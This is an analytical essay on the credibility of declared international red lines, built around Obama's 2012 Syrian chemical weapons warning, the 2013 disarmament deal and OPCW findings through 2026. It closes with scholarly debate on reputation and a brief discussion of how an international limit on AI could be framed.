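# Credibility of responses after a declared international red line is crossed

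## What a declared red line is and what makes a threat to enforce it believable

In international politics, a red line is a publicly declared limit on another party's conduct, with a stated or implied response if that party crosses it. Governments have drawn red lines around uranium enrichment, the sheltering of armed groups and the use of poison gas. The best-known is President Barack Obama's 2012 warning to Syria over chemical weapons. The phrase is fairly recent, but Robinson, Diehl and Pack point out in *Crossing the Red Line* that the practice is as old as threats. They class red lines as a form of coercive diplomacy, which means trying to change another state's behavior by threatening it instead of fighting it. Such a threat can work only if the response would hurt enough to matter and the other side believes it will come.

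A *crossing* is an act or state of affairs that the declared limit forbids. When Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, drew a line on a chart at the United Nations in 2012, the crossing he meant was Iranian enrichment of uranium beyond the stage he had marked. The *trigger* is the fact or finding that should set off the response under the declaration or agreement. It may be the crossing itself, but it is often a separate finding about it. If a treaty obliges its members to act when inspectors report secret enrichment, the trigger is the report, and members have no obligation under that provision to act on enrichment that inspectors don't report. *Attribution* means establishing who is responsible for a crossing. If shells filled with nerve agent land in a town that two armies are fighting over, attribution means establishing which army fired them.

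*Credibility* is how likely the target thinks it is that the speaker will carry out the threatened response. If a ruler threatened with air strikes privately puts the chance of them at one in ten, the threat has little credibility, however many aircraft the other side has. *Resolve* is willingness to accept the losses that carrying out a threat would bring. A president who would accept dead pilots and a lost election to launch those strikes has a great deal of it. The target can only guess at resolve from what the president says and does, and a president with none has every reason to talk as though he had plenty.

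Threats also differ in their aim. *Deterrence* is threatening to prevent an act, as when a nuclear power promises to retaliate if anyone attacks it. *Compellence* is threatening to make someone stop or undo an act, as when Turkey demanded in 1998 that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, from its territory. Robinson and colleagues note that compellent threats usually carry a deadline, while a deterrent line stands for as long as the speaker chooses to maintain it. Success is also easier to recognise with compellence, because the target visibly does what the speaker demanded. When a deterrent threat seems to work, nothing happens, and Freedman, in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, asks how anyone can be sure that the threat was the reason, since perhaps nobody meant to attack. Once the target has crossed a red line, a speaker who wants to restore the old situation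 has to switch from deterrence to compellence, and the target may now use deterrence to protect the new status quo.

### Why a public threat can be more believable, and why it can trap the speaker

Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to bring game theory into the study of foreign policy, began with the example of haggling. A buyer would call an offer final whether or not it was, so the seller learns little from the claim. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces how Schelling applied this point to the Cold War. In 1954 the United States announced that it would answer even minor attacks on its allies with general nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Since the Soviets could retaliate, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, and an opponent could reasonably guess that the United States would give up an ally's territory instead. Schelling's remedy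 was for the side making a threat to tie its own hands by making backing down impossible or very damaging to itself.

A public declaration can make a threat believable through *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out. Suppose a strike would do a president 10 units of harm and letting a crossing pass would do him 6. He will let it pass, and a target that knows this will cross. Now suppose he has publicly declared a red line, and retreating from it would do him another 5 units of harm in ridicule and lost votes. Letting the crossing pass would now do him 11 units of harm, more than the strike would, so he will strike. A target that knows this has a new reason to hold back. In Fearon's model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, audience costs rise the longer the public confrontation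 goes on.

With the same figures, declaring a red line can leave the president worse off. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) warns that an adversary can ignore a red line. If the target does cross it, the president now loses at least 10, whereas he would have lost 6 had he stayed silent. If a strike turns out to mean a loss of 20, he backs down after all and loses 11.

Scholars disagree about how far leaders accept this bargain. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared tying hands with sinking costs, which means spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops, whether or not a challenge comes. In his model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Reiter thinks real leaders mostly refuse to do so, because they fear the wrong war so much that they keep a way out even if this makes their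 threats less credible. He finds flexible language in every alliance treaty since 1945. The North Atlantic Treaty is arguably the firmest promise of defence the United States has made, yet Michael Mazarr, in *Understanding Deterrence*, points out that under Article 5 each member need only take "such action as it deems necessary". If Reiter is right, a sensible target will check the wording of a red line for ways the leader could avoid enforcing it. The figure of 5 in the example above may also be too high, since Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any evidence of audience costs in crises since 1945.

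International law can give a target another reason to doubt a threat. States may lawfully use force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the approval of the UN Security Council, which requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Many red lines concern conduct that is not an attack on the speaker and may not even be illegal, such as building up the capacity to make a weapon. Robinson and colleagues argue that a target will discount a threat that the speaker could carry out only by breaking the law, though they concede that legal considerations are not always decisive.

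### From the crossing to the consequence

Even a speaker who fully means the threat has to get through five steps before the target feels anything.

1. The target understands the line. It has to know what the speaker forbids and have some idea of what will follow. Freedman holds that deterrence works best when red lines are unambiguous, have stood for some time and protect vital interests.
2. Someone detects the crossing.
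3. Investigators attribute it. This can be the hard part when the target works through proxies or computer networks, and punishment needs an identified culprit.
4. Those who made the threat decide on a response.
5. They carry the response out, and keep it up for long enough to hurt.

In *Foreign Affairs* in 1961, Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected that debates about arms control often dwelt on detecting violations rather than on what happened afterwards. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected a state that was considering cheating to go ahead if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He was pessimistic about the reaction because the injured country might care more about its long-term policies than about punishing one evasion. He also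 put little faith in world opinion because he thought people would forget the violation too quickly.

### When a crossing does not pay

A year earlier Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had put the condition for deterrence in words: the risk of detection may not stop a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. Turned into arithmetic, and simplified a good deal, the condition is that crossing does not pay when

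p(detected) × p(attributed) × p(response) × cost imposed > gain

Each p is the probability of one step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability of a response covers both deciding on it and carrying it out. The numbers in the table are invented, and in every row the target would lose four times as much from a response as it would gain by crossing the line.

| Case | Detected | Attributed | Response | Expected cost, as a multiple of the gain |
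|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Perfect detection and attribution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a response doubled | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.44 |

In the starting case, the target's expected loss is only 0.72 times what it stands to gain, so deterrence fails even though outsiders will very probably catch and identify the culprit and the punishment is severe. Perfect detection would raise this ratio only to 0.8, and adding perfect attribution would raise it to 1, where the target is indifferent. Doubling the chance of a response, with no improvement in the evidence, would raise the ratio from 0.72 to 1.44, and any chance above about 35 percent would be enough to deter. The chance of a response has much more room to improve because it starts at one in four, while detection is already at 0.9.

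Inspectors can still be worth the money. If outsiders had a one in ten chance of noticing a secret programme, detection would be the weak factor and it would make sense to spend on improving it. The chances also affect one another, since a government with solid evidence will find it easier to win the support of its parliament and allies.

The severity of the punishment matters as much as the chances. Iklé distinguished "restorative" measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, from punitive ones that go further. If a response only takes the gain away, the violator's loss equals its gain, and because the three chances multiply to less than one whenever there is any doubt about the outcome, the condition fails. Iklé's cheat, in the line that Roberts quotes, reasons "heads you lose, tails we're even". With the chances in the starting case, the loss would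 have to be about 5.6 times the gain to deter anyone. Governments may lack punishments that large. Robinson and colleagues observe that states that cross red lines are often already under heavy sanctions, which leaves little to add short of military action.

The formula leaves out several things. Its probabilities have to be the target's own estimates, because the target decides whether to cross. Freedman stresses that a threat's effect depends as much on how the target perceives it as on what the speaker intends. If the speaker would respond half the time but the target believes the chance is one in four, the target crosses, and the speaker may end up carrying out a threat that should have worked. A government preoccupied with other problems may not do the calculation at all.

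In Mazarr's reading of the history of aggression, states act from a desperate sense of necessity at least as often as from opportunism. A regime that expects to fall unless it crosses a red line by using a forbidden weapon weighs the punishment against its own collapse, so one that would deter an opportunist may barely matter to it.

The formula also assumes that a target that complies will not be punished. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, thinks many threats fail because the target expects to suffer even if it complies. He uses this to explain why American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on who is counting, despite the country's power. The target may expect the same sanctions to continue over some other demand, fear punishment from a second state that has promised nothing, or worry that a concession will reveal secrets and invite new threats.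 Saddam Hussein chose defiance after telling his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

The formula can account for this. If the target sees some chance of the same punishment even when it complies, only the difference between the two chances deters it. In the starting case, the chance of punishment after a crossing is 0.18. If the target sees a 0.10 chance of punishment even when it complies, the difference is 0.08, and the expected loss from crossing drops from 0.72 of the gain to 0.32. The steps a government takes to make its threat more believable also tend to make its promise of restraint less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. His main cases are attempts to make states give up or limit nuclear programmes, where he thinks assurance is harder to convey than in deterrence. The problem may therefore be milder for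 a line that nobody has crossed yet.

### Two forms a limit on AI could take

An international limit on artificial intelligence would have to get through the same five steps. It could take either of two forms.

A *categorical AI limit* is a rule that forbids a named AI capability, behaviour or use. One example is in the "Rome Declaration", which participants in an assembly on AI and nuclear weapons issued, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. According to the text posted by The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A state would cross this limit by setting up its forces so that a machine made that decision. The signatories want a treaty on the subject, but the rule falls short of a red line until governments threaten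 a response to violations.

A *probability ceiling* is a rule that the estimated chance of a defined AI catastrophe must stay below a stated number. For example, a rule might bar developers from running a system if a panel of assessors puts the chance that it will cause a million deaths within ten years above one in ten thousand. No satellite or inspector could observe the crossing of that line directly, because it depends on the panel's estimate, and a different panel might have put the same system below the limit.

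Whether the launch rule has been broken is a question of fact about how people and machines are arranged, although a state could hide the arrangement and lawyers could argue over which decision was final. The rule covers only launch decisions, while the ceiling would apply to any route to a million deaths, including routes nobody has thought of. Which form is the better trigger, meaning one that governments would act on and that a developer or state tempted to cross the line would expect them to act on?

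## The Syrian chemical weapons red line, from 2012 to the present

When Obama declared his red line in August 2012, Syria was in the second year of a civil war between President Bashar al-Assad's government and a divided armed opposition. Assad's army had a large arsenal of nerve agents and mustard gas, and Syria was one of the few countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans such weapons. U.S. officials feared both that Assad would use the arsenal and that someone more dangerous would get hold of it.

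### What Obama said on 20 August 2012

At a White House news conference, a reporter asked Obama whether he could see himself using the military in Syria, if only to secure the chemical weapons. Obama had no such plans for the moment. But he said a red line "for us" would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which "would change my calculus". A little later he repeated the warning, threatening "enormous consequences" for any movement "on the chemical weapons front or the use of chemical weapons".

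In the first version, "a whole bunch" puts the threshold somewhere above a single shell, while the second version has no threshold. Both cover movement, which an army in a civil war can hardly avoid if it wants to keep its weapons away from rebels. By saying his calculus would change, Obama committed himself to reconsidering. The Century Foundation, an American think tank that published a detailed account of the affair in early 2017, points out that he never explicitly promised military retaliation. PolitiFact (2013) read him more strictly, arguing that because the reporter had asked about force, the line had to mark the point where force came into play. Obama also didn't specify whether he would decide alone or with Congress and allies. He was addressing "other players on the ground" as well as Assad.

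Journalists soon simplified Obama's statement. According to ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013), the media's shorthand was that Assad would cross the line if he used chemical weapons against his own people. This rule was clearer than the one Obama had stated, and people would judge him by it.

### The attacks before Ghouta

In early 2013 the government and the opposition began accusing each other of small gas attacks. On 25 April the White House told senators in a letter that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Five days later a Fox News correspondent asked Obama whether he was putting American credibility at risk. Obama had told reporters, "We don't know how they were used, when they were used, who used them," according to TheBlaze's *Fox News' Ed Henry challenges Obama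 on Syria's chemical weapons* (2013). He said proof would cause him to "rethink the range of options", but it would not necessarily lead to a strike.

On 13 June the White House dropped its earlier doubts and announced that it had high confidence that Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times. It estimated that the attacks had killed between 100 and 150 people. Antony Blinken, Obama's deputy national security adviser, had said that "superpowers don't bluff", but the administration responded only by promising more support to the armed opposition, which the United States already backed.

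Obama could defend this on the wording, because a few small attacks are arguably not "a whole bunch". But the same wording gave Assad, or whichever of his commanders made these decisions, reason to think small attacks were safe, without indicating how large an attack could be and still count as small.

### Ghouta, and the trouble with striking

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, the rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The rockets were few and short-range, and the Century Foundation estimates that they held less than half a ton of sarin in total. It was the deadliest chemical attack since Saddam Hussein gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. The United States counted 1,429 dead, and British intelligence at least 350. French intelligence could confirm 281 from videos but thought the true figure might be as high as 1,500. By any of these counts, the attack met Obama's threshold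 of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being used. Assad denied responsibility, though the Century Foundation notes that there was extensive circumstantial evidence against him and that he had no convincing alternative explanation.

The quantity no longer mattered, and the difficulty was now how to respond. A strike heavy enough to shake the government might bring it down and leave the weapons to whoever reached the depots first. It would also invite escalation by Russia and Iran, and could wreck Obama's secret nuclear talks with Iran. A light strike would let Assad say he had defied a superpower. The Pentagon doubted that it could deliver a strike between those two extremes. It also estimated that air attacks would eliminate 25 to 30 percent of the chemical arsenal, and Derek Chollet, an assistant secretary of defence at the time, later called even that figure the best case.

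Carrying out Obama's threat would therefore not have achieved what he most wanted. A lack of resolve, the usual explanation for a failed red line, played some part, but the planners also weren't confident that a strike would work. Critics can fairly answer that he should have worked this out before August 2012.

### The votes of 2013

Britain was expected to join the strikes, but on 29 August the House of Commons defeated the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. The motion only accepted the principle of military action and required a second vote before British forces could take part. France stayed ready to send aircraft, and Turkey wanted a campaign lasting months. The rest of NATO would not take part, and the Arab League would not call for strikes.

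Most American voters also opposed a strike. A Reuters poll published on 24 August, three days after the Ghouta attack, found 60 percent against and 9 percent in favour. Audience costs therefore gave Obama little reason to carry out his threat, and he would probably have lost more support at home by striking than by backing down. Foreign policy commentators, Syrian exiles and a few allied governments did want him to keep his word, but they could not vote him out of office.

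On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided on a strike but would first ask Congress to approve it, though he insisted that he could act without its approval. In Stockholm four days later, he said that the world, rather than he, had set the red line, referring to the governments that had outlawed chemical weapons. That same day the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a limited use of force by 10 votes to 7. Support was growing slowly in the full Senate, but approval looked hopeless in the House of Representatives, where most Republicans and many Democrats were opposed. Some members suspected that Obama would be glad to lose. To win over doubters, Secretary of State John Kerry promised on 9 September that the strikes would be "unbelievably small", which can't have strengthened the threat to the Syrian government. Neither chamber held a floor vote.

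### The disarmament deal

At the same London press conference, a CBS reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said he could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that it obviously couldn't be done. Within an hour and a half, by Kerry's later account, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, telephoned to say it was a good idea. Obama and President Vladimir Putin of Russia had already discussed something similar in St Petersburg, so it was less of an accident than it looked. On 10 September Obama told the nation that he was putting off the strikes.

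Kerry and Lavrov signed a framework in Geneva on 14 September, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made the framework binding. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, was responsible for carrying it out.

Resolution 2118 also contained a new, much better drafted red line. The Council decided that if Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in Syria made "any use of chemical weapons", it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and military force. The phrase "a whole bunch" had left unclear how much use would cross the line, and "any use" settled that. But the resolution did not name the measures, so the Council would have to agree on them later, and Russia, Assad's ally, could veto any proposal.

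Syria declared 1,328 metric tonnes of chemical agents, according to OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* noted at the time that this was about a third more than outside governments had assumed. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014), which ran the removal, reported on 23 June 2014 that the last 7.2 percent had left the country. The Syrian government had said that fighting made the storage site unreachable. Germany's foreign minister, quoted by the Arms Control Association, complained that the shipment was nearly six months late. CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says* reported that the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, instead stressed that nobody had ever removed an entire category of weapons of mass destruction from a country in civil war.

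The deadline for destroying Syria's chemicals was the end of June 2014, but an American company did not destroy the final 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, in Texas, until January 2016, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. Some of the cylinders had corroded badly. Inspectors later confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities on its list.

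Assad's agreement to give up his chemical weapons is surprising, given how weak the threat of a strike had become. By early September 2013 he could see that the British Parliament had rejected military action and that the US House would probably do the same. One explanation is that even a modest chance of American strikes, which might destroy his air force and perhaps lose him the war, could outweigh the value of weapons he had just found very awkward to use. Another is that Russia pressed him to agree because it wanted to keep the Americans out. The two explanations are compatible, and the threat of force mattered in both.

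The form of the demand also helped. Assad had to hand over objects that inspectors could count, and he could be fairly sure that no strike would follow if he complied, because the OPCW needed his officials to reach the depots. Pauly's assurance dilemma therefore hardly arose. Assad's opponents later resented the assurance this gave him.

All these figures cover only what Syria declared. On the day the last shipment left, Üzümcü would not certify that Syria was free of chemical weapons, Deutsch reported for Reuters in *Syria hands over remaining chemical weapons for destruction*. His inspectors could confirm the removal of what Assad had listed, but they did not yet know what he had left off.

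### Chlorine, then sarin again

On 11 April 2014, ten weeks before the final shipment sailed, activists in the village of Kafr Zita reported that a military helicopter had dropped poison gas. The gas was chlorine, which factories use to make plastics and bleach and waterworks use to purify water, so the OPCW had not treated it as part of the weapons programme. But dropping it on people still counts as using a chemical weapon, which Syria had promised seven months earlier never to do.

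In late April 2014 the OPCW set up a mission to gather evidence. The Century Foundation notes that reports of gas attacks fell sharply from May to July and picked up again in August, but it does not claim to know why. Scrutiny alone may have deterred attacks for a while. In September the mission announced "compelling confirmation" that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon "systematically and repeatedly" in northern Syria, but it had no mandate to identify who was responsible. By the end of 2016, a second panel with that mandate had attributed three chlorine bombings to the Syrian government and one mustard gas attack to the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of Syria and Iraq.

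The plain wording of Resolution 2118 now required the Council to respond. Britain and France drafted a mild resolution that would have banned helicopter sales to the Syrian government, sanctioned named officials and institutions, and provided for further inspections, without threatening force. A Russian deputy foreign minister called sanctions "categorically unacceptable", and Russia and China vetoed the draft in February 2017. By then the United States had imposed its own sanctions on several Syrian officials.

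The Syrian air force used sarin again at Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and then, on 4 April, at Khan Shaykhun in Idlib province, where it killed more than eighty people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which the aircraft had flown. This was the first armed response to a Syrian gas attack. President Donald Trump, who had been in office for eleven weeks, had not declared a red line of his own, and in 2013 he had publicly urged Obama to leave Syria alone. He asked neither Congress nor the Security Council for authorization.

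The April 2017 strike on Shayrat did not end the use of gas. A helicopter dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018, and on 7 April chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, one of the Ghouta suburbs. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at a research centre in Damascus and two storage sites near Homs. This time the British government did not consult Parliament first.

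It is unclear whether the strikes of 2017 and 2018 deterred chemical attacks. The OPCW's investigators have attributed no sarin attack to a date after Khan Shaykhun, so the first strike may have persuaded Assad that nerve agents were no longer worth the risk but that chlorine still was. After the second strike, reports of chlorine attacks also became rare, though the OPCW was still examining an alleged attack at Tallet al-Kbayneh on 19 May 2019 in March 2026, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). However, rebels surrendered Douma straight after the attack there, and the government retook most of the other enclaves in the following months, so it had fewer besieged towns to attack. The timing is consistent with both deterrence and a lack of targets, and there is no good way to separate the two.

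The remaining responses were slow. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states gave its staff the power to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, list its remaining weapons and settle the questions about its declaration. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended several of its rights in the organisation, including its vote. Newsday (2026) reported that no member had received that penalty before. The suspension probably mattered little to a government that had survived two rounds of missile strikes.

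### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

A rebel offensive drove Assad from power in December 2024. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led it, promised to protect the chemical weapon sites and never use such weapons, a pledge True noted on Britain's behalf in *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council*. Israel didn't wait to see whether the group would keep its promise. It bombed what its foreign minister called "residual chemical weapons capabilities" to keep them from radicals, as Flatoff (2026) recounts in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

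For the first time, the OPCW was dealing with a Syrian government that wanted its inspections to succeed. When its teams returned in March 2025, they had information on more than 100 locations that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad had declared. Of the 26 questions they had raised about his declaration since 2014, 19 were still open in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By then, the teams had visited a little over 20 of the locations, and the new authorities had handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages.

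The work has had setbacks. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that former weapons experts had told them about, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. A day later they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw pieces that may have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation. In March the inspectors had to leave the country for some weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

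In May, Syrian and OPCW teams found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, and raw ingredients for sarin, at undeclared sites in the coastal and central regions, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. The rockets were the type that hit Ghouta in 2013. The bombs matched those used in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Assad's government had repeatedly claimed to have no active programme after 2014. Britain's delegate told the Security Council that the finds disproved this, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

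Since then Syria has done what it was supposed to do in 2013. In June it amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents that it had never listed before. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were empty and belonged to a category that Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) defines as unfilled munitions and the equipment for releasing chemicals.

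In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that it believes Assad's forces used to make or deliver chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, the state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Nobody knows how much is left. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told the magazine Flatoff writes for that he doesn't expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration.

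### Success or failure?

Americans have argued about the outcome since September 2013, often without agreeing on what the red line was for. If its purpose was to deter the use of chemical weapons, it failed. Syrian forces used sarin in the year after Obama spoke, used it on a huge scale at Ghouta, and used chlorine and sarin again after Resolution 2118 had turned the line into an obligation imposed by the Security Council. The threat that followed Ghouta was meant, at least from the moment Kerry answered the CBS reporter, to make Assad give up his chemical weapons, and he gave up a large part of them. Most of the disagreement is about how much this partial success of compellence makes up for the failure of deterrence.

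Defenders of the deal judge it by the tonnes of chemical weapons it removed. Chollet called it an "ugly win" that "made us all safer". The alternative was air strikes, which on the Pentagon's best estimate would have destroyed 30 percent of the arsenal and left the rest with an angry government in the middle of a civil war. Kerry added that the Islamic State, which seized large parts of Syria in 2014, might have captured some of what remained. Defenders also point to the number of deaths. An opposition-friendly tally cited by the Century Foundation lists about 130 reported chlorine attacks by the government in the two years from 2014, with around 70 people killed, whereas the Ghouta attack killed hundreds in a few hours.

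Even after the discoveries of 2026, the deal appears to have removed a larger share of Assad's chemical weapons than a strike would have destroyed. If a strike could have destroyed 30 percent of everything he had, including what he hid, the deal would have removed a smaller share only if he had hidden about 3,100 tonnes on top of the 1,328 he declared. Nothing found so far suggests a hidden arsenal more than twice the size of the declared one. Weight is a poor measure of danger, though. One percent of the declared stock is about 13 tonnes, and the rockets at Ghouta carried less than half a ton of sarin. When the Century Foundation published its account in early 2017, it could still argue that even if Assad had kept some of his old chemical agents, he had not dared to use them. A few weeks later, the attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun showed that he had.

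Critics point to the number of attacks and to what Assad gained. In the Washington Institute's *Red Line Revisited*, Michael Singh argues that the deal only partly disarmed Syria, because the government controlled the inspectors' movements and security and used that control to obstruct them. Later evidence supports him on this. He adds that American officials accused Assad of further chemical attacks in 2015 but did nothing meaningful about them, which weakened the norm against chemical weapons. Leon Panetta, Obama's former defence secretary, held that once the president had drawn the line he had to enforce it, and that his failure to do so sent "a mixed message" to the world. It is harder to establish whether other governments acted on that message.

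Singh prefers to judge the policy that Obama carried out, not the hypothetical strike, since nobody can know how it would have gone. But a decision not to strike can be a mistake only if striking would have been better, and the strikes of 2017 and 2018 offer at least some evidence for both sides of that question. Neither drew the United States into the long war that Obama's defenders feared, and Russia did not retaliate, even though it had forces in Syria by then. But the first strike achieved, at most, a pause in the use of nerve agents, and chlorine attacks continued. Neither strike compelled Assad to hand anything over. Both were also safer to carry out than a strike in 2013 would have been, partly because the deal had already removed more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals from the country.

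The charge that the deal saved Assad is harder to weigh. He certainly benefited, because he escaped the strikes, and while the disarmament went on Washington had to treat his government as a partner and quietly suspend its demand that he go. Singh thinks that seeing the Americans back away may have encouraged Putin to send his air force to Syria in 2015. But the Century Foundation's account shows that Obama had never wanted Assad to fall without an acceptable successor, and none was available. A strike in September 2013 might have hurt Assad badly, but Obama deliberately planned small strikes that would not bring down the government. The rise of the Islamic State then gave Western governments another enemy in Syria.

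## Does an unanswered crossing weaken later threats?

When Panetta complained that Obama had sent the world a mixed message, he was relying on a common belief that if a state lets one crossing go unanswered, its next threat is less likely to be believed, even by a different opponent in a different dispute. Kerry made the same argument for strikes. But Harvey and Mitton (2016) recount in *Fighting for Credibility* that several well-known international relations scholars said in newspapers and blogs that summer that research had already disproved this belief.

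### The case for protecting a reputation

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gave the classic wording of the belief that an unanswered crossing weakens later threats when he wrote that "our threats are interdependent". He argued that the United States was in effect telling the Soviets that it had to react in one place because otherwise they would not believe it would react in another. If the Americans let the Soviets have California and then attacked them in full force when they reached for Texas, he wrote, the Soviets could "sue for breach of promise", because the Americans would have practically told them that they could have Texas too.

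A state can become committed in this way to defending a place it hardly wants. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast, after they lost the mainland in 1949. Schelling suspected that Washington might have preferred to see it fall that year. By 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the United States could not give it up under duress, because its relations with Communist China were now at stake. But Schelling did not think every such stake was worth a war. Mitton's *Selling Schelling Short* points to a passage that critics tend to leave out, in which Schelling says that the value of this kind of reputation "is not absolute".

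Fearon's theory of audience costs concerns a single crisis, but it has implications for later ones. In the theory, retreat does a leader more political damage at home as the confrontation goes on. A leader who would rather concede therefore has a reason to do it early, and an opponent can infer that one who hasn't is more likely to stand firm. If a president retreats from a public threat and suffers no damage at home, foreign governments may infer that the threat never committed him to act. Whatever they thought of his courage, they would then have reason to discount the next declaration.

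In *Credibility Matters*, Brands, Edelman and Mahnken list cases in which they think inaction had harmful consequences. Ronald Reagan did not meaningfully retaliate after Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, attacked the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983. When American officials later threatened Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father and predecessor, over his support for Hezbollah, he replied that he did not believe their threats. Brands and colleagues also argue that the American withdrawal from Vietnam encouraged Soviet and Cuban moves in Angola, and that weak responses to al-Qaeda in the 1990s encouraged Osama bin Laden. The Beirut case is the most useful because Assad himself said he doubted the threats, although a ruler under threat might well say so whatever he believed.

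Harvey and Mitton study American confrontations with much weaker states after the Cold War. In late 1998 the US envoy Richard Holbrooke warned Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, that he faced massive bombing if he refused American terms over Kosovo. Milosevic said he was sure the bombing would be "very polite". He had seen NATO's limited air campaign in Bosnia in 1995 and a series of Western deadlines that passed without consequence. NATO went on to bomb Yugoslavia for 78 days. Harvey and Mitton argue that the alliance's earlier hesitation had misled him, and that the mistake harmed both sides.

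Harvey and Mitton's account of Syria is more surprising, because they count September 2013 as a success for America's reputation. They think Assad took the lack of any response to eleven earlier chemical attacks as a sign of weakness, and so went too far at Ghouta. But American interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya also gave him and Putin reason to doubt that a strike Kerry had called "unbelievably small" would stay small. Harvey and Mitton conclude that the threat worked because of what the United States had done elsewhere, even though it had so little at stake in Syria that sceptics had expected the threat to fail.

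This argument is ingenious but thinly documented. Harvey and Mitton cite no record of what Assad or Putin thought, and say only that Russian officials "no doubt" explained Obama's domestic position to Assad. They also distinguish a specific reputation, formed within one crisis, from a general one that carries over between crises. A researcher can therefore explain defiance by one and surrender by the other, and Harvey and Mitton concede that without weights fixed in advance they could account for any case after the fact. If they are right about 2013, eleven unanswered crossings had not destroyed the credibility of the American threat, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a single one will.

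### The case that opponents look at the present

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks a leader who faces a threat asks whether the other side is strong enough to carry it out and has enough at stake to want to. If both are true, he told *The Atlantic*, the leader will believe the threat even if the country making it "has bluffed in the past" (quoted in Marquez 2014, *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*). On this view, a Chinese planner thinking about Japan would ask whether the US Navy could sink his fleet and how much Japan matters to Washington, and would give little thought to what the United States did in Syria.

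Press tested this on three sets of crises: German assessments of Britain and France in 1938–39, American and British assessments of the Soviet Union over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and American assessments of the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. The timing alone is weak evidence that the military balance caused this change, since the Allies were also making concessions to Hitler in those years. The reasons the Germans gave are therefore important evidence, and Press finds that they reasoned from the stakes and the military situation.

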